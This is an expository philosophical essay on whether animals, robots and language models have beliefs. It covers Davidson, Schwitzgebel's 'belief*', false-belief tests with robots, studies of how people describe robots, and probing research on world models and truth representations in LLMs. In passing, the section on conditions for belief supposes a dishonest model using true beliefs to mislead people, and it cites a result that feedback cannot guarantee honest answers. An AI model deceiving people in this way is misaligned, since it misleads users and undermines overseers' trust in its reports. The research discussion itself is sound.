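The philosopher Norman Malcolm thought that a dog could believe that a cat had gone up an oak tree. He denied only that the dog could have the thought that the cat had gone up the tree, because that would require the dog to be aware of its own awareness. So Malcolm agreed with Davidson that a creature needs language to think about its beliefs, but not that it needs language to have them. Davidson replied that we can't say what the dog's belief is about. He argued that believing something is a tree requires many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn, and he had no idea how to tell whether a dog has them.

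Jonathan Bennett stressed that we can explain animals' behaviour well by their beliefs and desires. Davidson conceded that such explanations work for dogs and frogs much as they do for people, and that we have no general and practical alternative, but he objected that in giving them we credit animals with far more structure than their behaviour calls for. Dennett would reject this objection, because he thinks that being reliably predictable in this way is what makes something a believer.

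Donald Weiss offered a harder case. Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and never meets anyone. He knows that fire softens metal, but one day he finds a metal that stays hard after he heats it. He paces, then sits motionless for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and hammers the metal out. Weiss concluded that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he must have had reflective thoughts, but complained that Weiss's wording assumed what Weiss was trying to prove. Since Arthur has never communicated with anybody, Davidson's theory implies that he has no beliefs, which many people would take as a reason to reject the theory.

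Defenders of animal belief can also question the argument about the coin. Suppose a dog digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and tries somewhere else. To explain this, we may need to say that the dog believed the bone was there and now doesn't, but not that it is thinking about its former belief. Davidson noticed this difference himself, since he said that surprise takes a step beyond a change of mind. He needed to show that a creature can't change its mind unless it can also take that step.

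He might ask what makes the dog's state false if the dog has no idea of falsity. Dretske and Millikan can answer that the state has a function and has failed to match what it is supposed to match. A frog that snaps at a pellet or a droid with a jammed sensor can be wrong in this way without understanding truth.

*NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* tries to combine the two approaches. It gives simple responses a modest, biologically based content that has no truth conditions, and still applies Davidson's demands to creatures that have concepts. If we extended this to machines, L could be about the door without being a belief that the door is locked.

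The mind-reader droid is an awkward case for Davidson. It represents what the troopers will conclude and expects them to be wrong, so it seems to have at least part of the concept of belief. But it applies that concept only to others, and Davidson's surprise requires applying it to oneself. Psychologists often test for the concept by asking children where someone with a false belief will look for an object, and researchers have given a version of this test to a robot.

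## The nursing robot that goes to the wrong drawer

Schwitzgebel imagines a nurse's robot assistant that leaves a patient's pills in a drawer. While it is away, somebody moves them. When the pills are due the next day, the robot goes straight to the old drawer. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be natural to explain this by saying that the robot believes the pills are still where it left them.

He based the case on the false-belief test that psychologists give to children. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look for it. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) traces the idea to a commentary that Dennett wrote in 1978 on whether chimpanzees understand minds. Wimmer and Perner turned it into an experiment in 1983.

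Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If nobody had moved the marble, a child could give the right answer just by pointing to it. Once Anne has moved it, the child has to consider what Sally thinks to point to the right place.

A child who passes the Sally-Anne test has a second-order belief, because she believes something about what Sally believes. The nursing robot is in Sally's position, so it needs only a false belief of its own, not an understanding of what beliefs are. But Sally is a doll and believes nothing, and children can still predict where she will look by attributing a false belief to her. We can easily explain the robot's trip in the same way, but that doesn't show that the robot has a belief.

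The trip itself is weak evidence that the robot believes the pills are in that drawer, because a robot that always goes there at nine o'clock would make the same mistake. An experimenter could test for this by moving the pills while the robot is watching. A robot that keeps track of the pills would then go to the new place, while one following a routine would still go to the old drawer. Shakey could have passed a simple version of this test if its list had included a statement about where the pills were.

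### When the door opens

Schwitzgebel expects the robot to do more than go to the wrong drawer. It should also be disposed to do the other things someone with this belief would do, both before and after finding the drawer empty. The table applies his examples to a droid that believes the lock will keep the searchers out, and then sees the door open with a trooper behind it.

| The nursing robot | The droid |
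|---|---|
| Tells others that the pills are in the drawer | Tells Threepio, if asked, that the searchers can't get in |
| Says the pills are supposed to be there and asks if somebody moved them | Protests that the door was locked and asks how the trooper opened it |
| Starts a search or calls for help | Looks for another way out or warns Threepio |
| At least doesn't offer the patient an empty hand | At least doesn't go on hiding as if the door were shut |

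The reflex droid would do badly and might lock the door again with the trooper inside. The planner would do better, because it could work out that the drain was now its best chance. But its design doesn't allow it to tell anyone anything or ask a question, so it has only some of the dispositions in the table. Artoo, as the film portrays it, could have all of them, with Threepio to translate.

A droid could also have good reasons not to do some of these things. If it stays silent when the trooper comes in, it may be hoping that he won't notice it. Its silence then wouldn't count against the belief, just as Joe's silence about his beer didn't.

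What the droid does next could also help show what it believed. Suppose Luke, rather than a trooper, opens the door. If the droid believed the door was locked, it was wrong and should check the bolt. If it believed only that the searchers would stay out, it hasn't been proved wrong, because Luke isn't one of them, although it now has a reason to worry.

### Belief with an asterisk

A robot might do everything in the left-hand column without being conscious. Schwitzgebel uses the term "belief*" for what such a robot would have. To believe* that the pills are in the drawer is to have the right behavioural dispositions and the right cognitive ones, such as a tendency to draw conclusions and form new intentions. He requires only that we can describe the cognitive dispositions in terms of the behaviour they lead to.

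For example, suppose the robot finds the drawer empty and concludes that the patient will get the pills late. For belief*, drawing this conclusion just means entering a state that makes the robot likely to do things such as warn a nurse or apologise to the patient. It doesn't matter whether being in that state feels like anything.

Schwitzgebel accepts that there is no sharp line between having a belief* and not having it. A robot might fetch the pills reliably but give confused answers about where they are. Someone who only wants the pills fetched could reasonably say that it knows* where they are, while someone relying on it to tell the night staff should be more careful. (He applies the same idea to systems that produce only text.)

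Belief without the asterisk also includes what Schwitzgebel calls phenomenal dispositions, or dispositions to have conscious experiences. A human nurse who believes that the pills are in the drawer may feel confident as she reaches for the handle, feel surprised when the drawer is empty, and think that somebody must have taken them. If the robot isn't conscious, it has none of these dispositions. It would then match one important part of the stereotype for this belief but depart sharply from another, so he says it is at best an in-between believer.

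This is different from saying that we don't know whether the robot believes. Even if we were certain that it had no experiences, its belief would still be an in-between case, just as a man with a little hair can be borderline bald even when we've counted every hair.

Schwitzgebel defends the role of experience in belief partly by describing odd cases. Someone might always act as if plaid dungarees were hideous but secretly feel delighted by them, or might experience only the sound of a trumpet on seeing them. We would probably hesitate to say that this person believes the dungarees are hideous. We have no difficulty attributing the belief to a paralysed person who has all the right feelings, because paralysis excuses the lack of behaviour.

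These cases don't quite settle what to say about the robot. A person who is secretly delighted has an experience that conflicts with the belief. The robot would have no experiences, so nothing in it would conflict with believing that the pills are in the drawer. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that people probably have different intuitions about beings that behave just like us but experience nothing.

He also argues that when we ask what people believe, we want to know about their inner lives and not only what they will do. If my friend thinks my new coat is ugly, I care, even if she will always be too polite to tell me. This is a good reason to include experience when we talk about what friends believe. It is less persuasive for a nursing robot, since most people who ask whether it knows where the pills are just want them delivered.

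### Does a believer have to be conscious?

Under Searle's connection principle, an unconscious state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. A robot that could never be conscious would therefore have no beliefs at all, not even in-between ones.

Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always think of things in some particular way. A trooper who has never learned chemistry might believe that there is water in a glass without believing that there is H₂O in it. Searle claimed that no facts about the trooper's behaviour or neurons could fully determine whether he thinks of the liquid as water or as H₂O. He concluded that a belief we aren't conscious of has a definite content only because it could give rise to a conscious thought with that content.

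Functionalists and interpretationists can decide whether the robot has a belief without asking whether it is conscious. For a functionalist, the robot believes the pills are in the drawer because it entered a state when it put them there, and that state, together with its goal of delivering them, sends it back. An interpretationist attributes the belief because a single false belief explains why the robot goes to the drawer, asks who moved the pills and searches for them.

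They can also answer Searle's argument about content. Suppose the robot has recorded that the pills are in the second drawer, but not that this drawer has the red label. It goes to the second drawer when we ask for the pills, but has to look when we ask what is in the drawer with the red label. This suggests that it represents the drawer by its position and not by its label. Searle could reply that behaviour always leaves other interpretations open, but the same may be true of what people say about their conscious thoughts.

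A more common argument for leaving out consciousness is that people, like the sleeping harbour master, have beliefs they aren't conscious of. A nurse may also walk to the right drawer while chatting about her holiday, without thinking about the pills. Her belief guides her without being conscious at the time, so a functionalist may ask why a state in the robot couldn't guide it in the same way.

Searle and Schwitzgebel can both answer that the nurse could become conscious of what she believes. If someone asked her where the pills were, the answer would come to mind, and she would feel surprised if the drawer turned out to be empty. Neither could happen in a robot that is never conscious. A belief can therefore guide someone without being conscious at the time, but it doesn't follow that something with no consciousness could have beliefs.

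This answer is less convincing when a belief can't easily become conscious. Suppose the nurse has a brain injury and can no longer bring to mind where the pills are, but still goes to the right drawer and changes course when she sees someone move them. Searle allowed that injury or repression might block a state that could still become conscious in principle. But he then has to explain what makes this true of a state that never does become conscious. If he says the state would produce conscious thoughts if the damage were repaired, a functionalist can reply that this is also part of its causal role, and ask why this part should be essential when the rest is still in place. Schwitzgebel can say more simply that the injured nurse is an in-between case.

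But Schwitzgebel's own argument about Trina and Jordan counts against his requirement. He wanted "believe" to name what the two of them have in common. A conscious nurse and an unconscious robot also have something in common, since both believe* that the pills are in the drawer. Why shouldn't "believe" name that too?

Schwitzgebel can answer that Trina and Jordan have the same experiences and differ only in their inner architecture, and that we seldom care about someone's architecture but do care whether they have an inner life. This is a fair answer, but it makes the meaning of "believe" depend on what we care about most. He accepts that we often care much more about what someone will do than about what they experience, and says he has no strong objection to a practical case for defining belief by behaviour alone.

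### Why the asterisk may disappear

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk. He thinks most scientists and most of the public agree that today's AI systems aren't conscious in any meaningful way, but that this agreement could soon break down. Once it does, he expects a long dispute, because every test for consciousness depends on assumptions someone can reasonably reject.

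Meanwhile, people will have to work with robots, and they will want to say that a delivery robot thinks the pavement is closed or that a companion robot remembers a friend's birthday. At first they may mean this as a loose comparison. But "believes-asterisk" is awkward to say, and after enough years of saying "believes", people may come to mean it literally. Asking whether robots really believe would then seem like "a philosopher's quibble".

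The prediction is about the word "belief", and it could come true without any change in the robots. The word "computer" used to mean a person who did calculations and now means a machine, but that change in meaning wasn't a discovery about those people. If "belief" comes to mean belief*, the nursing robot will have beliefs in the new sense, and we will need other words to ask whether it is conscious.

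Schwitzgebel thinks that the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko should welcome such a change. Posłajko doubts that any deep fact about what belief is would prevent us from changing how we use the word. A representationalist like Fodor would say that there is such a fact, and that people who called the table droid a believer would be wrong, however many there were.

### How people describe robots now

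Experiments on how people describe robots give some idea of whether this change has begun. In one, people judged a robot's behaviour much as they judged a human's. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 university students pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was drawn as a person for 47 of the students and as a humanoid robot for the other 43. In eight captioned scenes, Ellis mopped the floor, lied about having cooked dinner, made a fantastic cake, burned a cake, got a tip, broke a glass, was happy to be in the kitchen, and was frustrated over cooking.

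The students rated each behaviour on a seven-point scale. These were the averages:

| Question | Human Ellis | Robot Ellis |
|---|---|---|
| Was it intentional? | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Was it under Ellis's control? | 4.61 | 4.08 |
| Was it desirable? | 3.82 | 4.17 |

Only the difference in control was statistically significant, and it was small. The students also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each behaviour, including a conscious goal, a temporary state and an uncontrollable event. Most ratings were similar for the human and the robot, but 12 differed significantly, nine of them about goals or dispositions. For example, students found it less plausible that the robot burned the cake because of its disposition (2.5, against 3.4 for the human), perhaps because the Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean a personality trait. They found it more plausible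 that the robot burned the cake because of a conscious goal (2.3, against 1.4 for the human), although neither rating was high.

The students' answers don't show that they thought the robot had a mind. The captions had already said that Ellis lied and was frustrated, and the students couldn't answer that a robot does neither. None of the questions was about belief. Thellman and colleagues also point out that we understand why Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks who steal his pancakes, even though we don't think he exists. The students may likewise have judged the robot's behavior without thinking it had a mind.

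People may be more cautious when they can choose their words. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2014 experiment by Fiala and colleagues in which people preferred to say that a robot "identified" the location of a box rather than "knew" it. They also note that people who describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms may deny that it has a mind when asked directly. This suggests that people who talk about robots' minds often don't mean it literally, and that Schwitzgebel's change of meaning was still incomplete when these experiments took place.

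Brain scans have also shown differences in how people respond to humans and robots. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes a study by Chaminade and colleagues (2012) in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a small humanoid robot supposedly using a strategy, and a random number generator. Two brain regions that the researchers associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the human. But the game was very simple, and later studies have partly revised this result. Datteri adds that telling players what sort of opponent they have doesn't ensure that they think of it as the researchers intended.

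### Choosing between two captions

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a questionnaire for measuring how readily people describe a robot in mental terms. It has 34 items, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. A slider below the photographs has a description in mental terms at one end and a description in mechanical terms at the other. In one item, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's hand while she looks away. People move the slider towards "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" or towards "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". The score runs from 0 for entirely mechanical to 100 for entirely mental.

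The researchers collected answers online from 106 people. The items had a reliability of 0.83 out of a maximum of 1, which suggests that they all measure much the same thing. Scores didn't differ between scenes where iCub was alone and scenes where it was with people, and they weren't related to respondents' education. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) later developed a similar task in two further studies and also found it reliable.

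But reliable scores may not measure what people believe about robots. Datteri points out that someone can choose the caption about cheating without thinking that iCub wanted to cheat. Some people may choose it to please the experimenter, while others may avoid it because they don't want to look naive. Even sincere respondents may be treating iCub as if it had a desire just to make sense of the photographs.

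Outside experiments, too, people can mean different things when they say that the nursing robot thinks the pills are in the drawer. An engineer may mean only that a certain place in its memory contains the drawer's number. A child playing with the robot may mean that it thinks so in the game. A nurse may find the sentence a handy way to work out where the robot will go, and have no opinion about whether it has a mind. Someone who thinks the robot really has beliefs could use the same sentence.

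Thellman and Ziemke therefore separate four questions:

- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing them help people predict what robots will do?

They hold that someone can ascribe a belief to a robot, as people do to cartoon characters, without taking a position on whether the belief is real. This is true if ascribing a belief just means talking or predicting as if the robot had one. But "ascribe" can also mean thinking that the robot has the belief, and nobody can think that while having no view about whether the belief is there. Someone might say figuratively that the robot has a belief, but it is hard to see what it would mean to think so figuratively.

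The difference matters for Schwitzgebel's forecast. If people increasingly choose the mental captions, they may have started to use "believes" literally, or they may still not mean it literally. To tell which, researchers would have to ask people what they mean by the word, and people might not have a settled answer.

### Two nurses who expect different things

Datteri mainly criticizes these studies for examining only half of the intentional stance. They test whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on them, and a person can do either without the other.

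Suppose two nurses both say the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer and wants to give them to the patient. The first expects it to act sensibly when it finds the drawer empty, by asking who moved the pills or looking elsewhere. The second expects it to close its hand on nothing, roll to the bed and offer the patient an empty hand. Given a picture of the robot at the drawer, both would choose the same caption about what it thinks and wants, but only the first expects it to behave as Schwitzgebel thinks a believer* should.

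The second nurse may simply know some rules about the robot, such as "if it wants the pills and believes they are in drawer X, it goes to drawer X". She can use this rule to predict what the robot will do without asking whether the rule is sensible, so she needn't think of the robot as irrational either. Datteri notes that people could even ascribe a faulty rule of reasoning to a robot. For example, it might believe that a drawer is locked if there are pills in it, find a locked drawer, and conclude that there must be pills inside. Someone who knew the robot reasoned this way could predict the mistake.

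We can also treat a robot as rational without mentioning its beliefs. Datteri's example is a method that the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis. We specify a system's goal, its surroundings and how much it can compute, then predict that it will do whatever works best within those limits. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, but we don't have to say that it wants anything.

For the nursing robot, though, rational analysis comes close to reintroducing beliefs. Anderson describes the surroundings only as far as the system has access to them. If we left out where the robot last saw the pills, we couldn't explain why it goes to the old drawer when a better one is available. Including this means describing a record that guides the robot and can be out of date, and a functionalist might well call that record a belief.

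Datteri also questions whether the mechanical captions in the questionnaire are free of mental terms. In one item, a girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her. The mechanical caption is that iCub tracked her hand movements. But to track a hand, iCub arguably needs an inner representation of where the hand is. A respondent who chooses this caption might still think that iCub has states with content and that they mechanically cause its movements.

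These distinctions affect what people do around robots. A pedestrian may be sure that a driverless car wants to avoid hitting her, but still step back from the kerb because she doesn't trust it to act sensibly on that desire. She would probably score high on a questionnaire about whether mental words apply to the car, but we couldn't predict from her score whether she would cross the road.

### Testing people's predictions

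A more direct method is to ask people to predict what a robot will do. Thellman and Ziemke recommend false-belief tests for this, because someone who ignores what the robot has and hasn't seen will usually make the wrong prediction.

Children can pass such tests. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Robot Mind*, tested 40 children aged five to seven, half of them autistic, with a social robot in the role usually played by a doll or a person. In one task, somebody moved an object. In the other, a container held something unexpected, so anyone who hadn't looked inside would guess its contents wrongly. Most of the non-autistic children attributed a false belief to the robot. As with Sally, this is evidence about the children, not about whether the robot believed anything.

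Adults have more trouble predicting a robot's behaviour when its senses might be very different from ours. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) gave 155 people a false-belief task based on where people look in anticipation of what will happen next. To predict what the robot would do, participants had to work out what it could perceive. They gradually improved by watching it interact with its surroundings, but being told what it could perceive didn't seem to help much.

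The nursing robot could easily cause this sort of confusion. Suppose its sensors can't detect anything behind glass, and a nurse moves the pills from one glass-fronted cabinet to another while the robot is facing her. She may assume that it saw the move. When it goes to the old cabinet, she may think it is broken or stubborn, although it is acting sensibly on an outdated record. She would be mistaken about what the robot believes*, and deciding whether it was conscious wouldn't help her avoid that mistake.

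It also doesn't seem to matter much whether these tests use the word "belief". Thellman and Ziemke cite a large review of false-belief studies, which found that children did about equally well whether the experimenter asked where someone thinks an object is or where that person will look for it. If the same holds for adults predicting what robots will do, those who drop the asterisk will do no worse than those who keep it, so there is little practical reason to keep it.

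False-belief tests still don't fully distinguish between the two nurses, because both correctly expect the robot to go to the old drawer. Datteri suggests adapting an experiment that Gergely and colleagues (1995) carried out with one-year-olds. The infants repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path. One group saw it go round an obstacle, so the detour made sense, while the other group saw the same detour with the obstacle behind the ball, where it blocked nothing. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants who had seen the ball go round it were more surprised when the ball took the curved path again than when it went straight, although they were used to the curved path.

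An experimenter could try this with the nursing robot by letting people watch it go round a trolley on its way to the drawer, and then taking the trolley away. People who think the robot went round the trolley because it was in the way should now expect it to go straight to the drawer, while people who think it follows a fixed route should expect the same detour.

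## The language model trained to predict

The nursing robot has to open a drawer while a patient waits, whereas a language model in its basic form only continues a text. The first stage of the model's training rewards only prediction. If correct prediction were enough for belief, a good language model would be one of the clearest examples of a machine that holds beliefs.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It then gives every possible next token a probability. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one. In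 training, a program compares these probabilities with the next token of a real passage, then adjusts the model slightly so that it gives that token a higher probability next time. Developers usually then have people rate the model's answers and train it further to make the highly rated kind more likely.

Suppose the text so far is "The trooper tried the door. It was", and the model gives "locked" a probability of 0.6. This is the probability that the next word is "locked". The passage could come from a novel, so there may be no real door, and the prediction can be checked only against the next word. The probability also depends on what people write down. Writers seldom mention that somebody tried a door and it opened as usual, so the model may be right to give "locked" a much higher probability than anyone should give to a real door being locked. By contrast, a droid that expects a door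 to be locked is wrong if the door opens, regardless of what anyone writes about it.

Some critics conclude that a language model can't know or believe anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but keeping track of the truth often helped them leave descendants. Similarly, keeping track of a door might help a model predict sentences about it. If Threepio slid back the bolt two pages ago, a model that had kept track of the door would now give "locked" a lower probability. So the training doesn't settle whether the model represents doors or only patterns of words, and the quality of its predictions may not settle it either.

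### Good directions from a bad map

In an early test, Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "east, north", on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). They trained some models on shortest routes, some on routes varied to mimic the effects of traffic, and others on random walks. The models learned only to predict the next turn and were never given the map.

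Nearly every turn the models predicted was possible, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their inner states also seemed to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's directions, it contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' ability to find routes broke down when the researchers introduced detours. Shakey, which stored its map as sentences, could plan a way round a blocked door.

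Vafa and colleagues explain how a bad model can predict so well with a version of the game Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is legal if the column still has room. Suppose a program picks one of the seven columns at random every time, without keeping any record of the game. If each column holds 1,000 discs, it can contain any number from 0 to 1,000, and all but one of those 1,001 possibilities leave room for another disc. The share of possible positions in which every column has room is therefore

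(1,000/1,001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

In all those positions the program is certain to make a legal move, although it has no information about the board.

A model that was exactly right about which moves could come next, after every possible sequence, would have to have the structure of the game right. But a model can be right about the next move almost every time without being close to right about the board, because two different positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. A model should accept the same directions after two routes that lead to the same street corner, and when the routes lead to different corners, it should recognise directions that are possible from only one of them.

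The same could happen with doors. A locked door and a closed but unlocked one look the same until somebody tries the handle. A model trained on stories in which people mostly walk past doors could predict nearly every word without distinguishing locked doors from unlocked ones.

### Five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round a sun. The network's average squared error in predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet hasn't moved.

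The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They reasoned that a network which already represented masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn to calculate forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and trained it to fill in the rest, which it did badly.

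They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. Three of them didn't contain the distance, and one made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which has no physical meaning. A simple method showed that the task was possible. It had the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The program found Newton's law from those estimates every time.

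Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them labelled only as an "outcome", and had to estimate the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The test was small, covering only five solar systems and models from 2025. But the models' training text included plenty about gravity, so the test illustrates that a system can have a law available in words and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

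Their results for the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn as much about the board as their original task requires. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained one of them to report the position on the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves correct. Even so, after a little further training, a network that had learned to predict moves could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had started from scratch.

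### Kepler's network and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure partly to how it received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every interval as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as two random words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had put the intervals only roughly in order. A network can't work out the pull of gravity without a good estimate of the distance to the sun.

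They gave their own networks positions as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. This fixed the problem with distance, but the networks still didn't form a precise representation of force. The results depended on how many past positions a network could use. The table shows how well they could read each quantity from a network's inner activity, where 1 is perfect.

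| Past positions available | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The first network resembles the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who worked out that planets move in ellipses but couldn't explain why. It seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's path so far and continue the curve. The second is more like Newton. If Δ*t* is the time between observations and **a** is the acceleration due to gravity, then, for short intervals,

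next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + **a**(Δ*t*)².

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. A network with only two positions needs something equivalent to **a** to bend the path correctly, but a network with a hundred positions can extend the curve they form.

The Keplerian network also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less precisely. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world.

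Their result for the Newtonian network has limits too. They read the forces with probes, which can find information that a network doesn't use. The sun in their simulations also always had the same mass, so the strength of gravity depended only on the planet's position. In the 2025 study, the sun's mass varied tenfold, which made the law harder to learn.

None of this rules out that the networks have expectations. Kepler didn't need Newton's law to believe that Mars would be in a certain place on a certain night. A network might likewise expect a planet to appear somewhere without representing anything about gravity. But we can't infer from its success that it represents whatever we would have used to make the same prediction.

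### Four conditions for an inner belief

We can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by asking which one they would rather bet on. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this won't work on a language model, because it can't collect winnings and may not want them. They recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and affects what the model writes. They give four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, each of which can be met more or less fully.

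The first requirement is accuracy. The state that researchers read should correctly mark most sentences about settled facts that the model has had every chance to learn, such as "Paris is the capital of France". But facts like these are also widely believed and easy to look up, so a probe could be detecting either of those properties instead of truth. One set of probes from 2023 seemed to detect truth very well until Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that its test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

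The state should also be coherent. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check coherence even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough, because a model might keep a coherent record of what is true in *Star Wars*, including that the door is locked, without treating any of it as fact.

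Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work on every subject. A probe trained on sentences about cities, for example, should also work on sentences about numbers. A 2023 study offers some evidence that models don't meet this condition, since the pattern that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. They include the condition largely because a uniform state would be far more useful to researchers. That makes it a doubtful requirement for belief, since a person's beliefs don't depend on how easily a brain scanner could read them.

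The last condition is that the model uses its internal representation of what is true. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain. Researchers then change its activity so that it represents the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on the state they changed. It is generally hard to know what change in behavior to look for, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help an honest model inform people, but they would also help a dishonest model mislead them.

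These failures all come from research published between 2022 and 2024. They are evidence against particular methods of reading beliefs from the models of that time, but a faulty probe doesn't show that those models had no beliefs. The failures are even weaker evidence about newer models.

Asking a model what it believes doesn't avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on a model's behaviour can't guarantee that it will answer honestly.

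### What the answers alone can show

Schwitzgebel takes the opposite approach and looks only at what a model writes and is disposed to write. He isn't asking whether it is conscious, so the question is whether it has beliefs*, with the asterisk. To believe* that Paris is the capital of France, a text-only system should:

- consistently give that answer when someone asks;
- often bring the fact in when it bears on another question;
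- rarely deny it, claim not to know it, or deny something that obviously follows from it;
- commonly combine it with other things it believes* to reach conclusions that matter to what it is writing;
- continue to do all this unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

In early 2025, two well-known models failed on other subjects. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes wouldn't choose until he pressed it. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply, it answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and settled on cobalt, which is correct. He thought it was probably wrong to credit the models with beliefs* on these matters.

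The manganese example is the stronger of the two. Many people have no settled opinion about waffles and eggs and would answer differently on different days. But someone who contradicts himself about iron within a few lines either doesn't know where it is in the periodic table or isn't paying attention.

On common knowledge, such as the capital of France, Schwitzgebel found that language models were very stable and drew the right conclusions. He cites *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* (2026), by Ganapini, Sokol and Chawla, as a counterpoint. He also notes that models are changing fast, so we can't judge what later ones believe from the mistakes of two models from March 2025. His conditions are easy to apply to any model. An experimenter could ask the manganese question a hundred times, in new conversations and different words, and count how often the answers agree with one another and with what the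 model writes about iron and cobalt.

A model that passed would have shown much more than good prediction of the next word, because the conditions concern how its answers fit together. The conditions still wouldn't satisfy everyone, because Block's table of conversations would also meet them if its programmers had been careful.

### Agents that keep their memories in English

A basic language model keeps no record from one conversation to the next. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which do keep records because they combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. Their main example comes from a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, whose agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and recorded its observations in a file as English sentences.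 The language model then picked out the important ones, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One agent's goal was to organise a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires on most accounts of belief. An interpretationist has good reason to ascribe to it the goal of holding a party, because little else connects its many conversations. A dispositionalist who doesn't require experience can point out that the agent acts on what it has recorded to get what it wants. For a representationalist, the sentences in the file have content and affect what the agent does, much like the statements on Shakey's list. On Schwitzgebel's account, the agent could be an in-between believer even if it isn't conscious. The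 clearest exception is a kind of functionalism that defines the role of belief by human psychology, because the agent's internal workings are so different from ours.

On many of these accounts, simpler systems also have beliefs. Some dispositionalist views hold that a program that has learned from rewards has beliefs if it responds to changes around it in ways that serve its goals. Such programs could include the hide-and-seek players. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about self-driving cars. They also doubt the case for a language model by itself, because its desires may not be stable enough to make it an agent.

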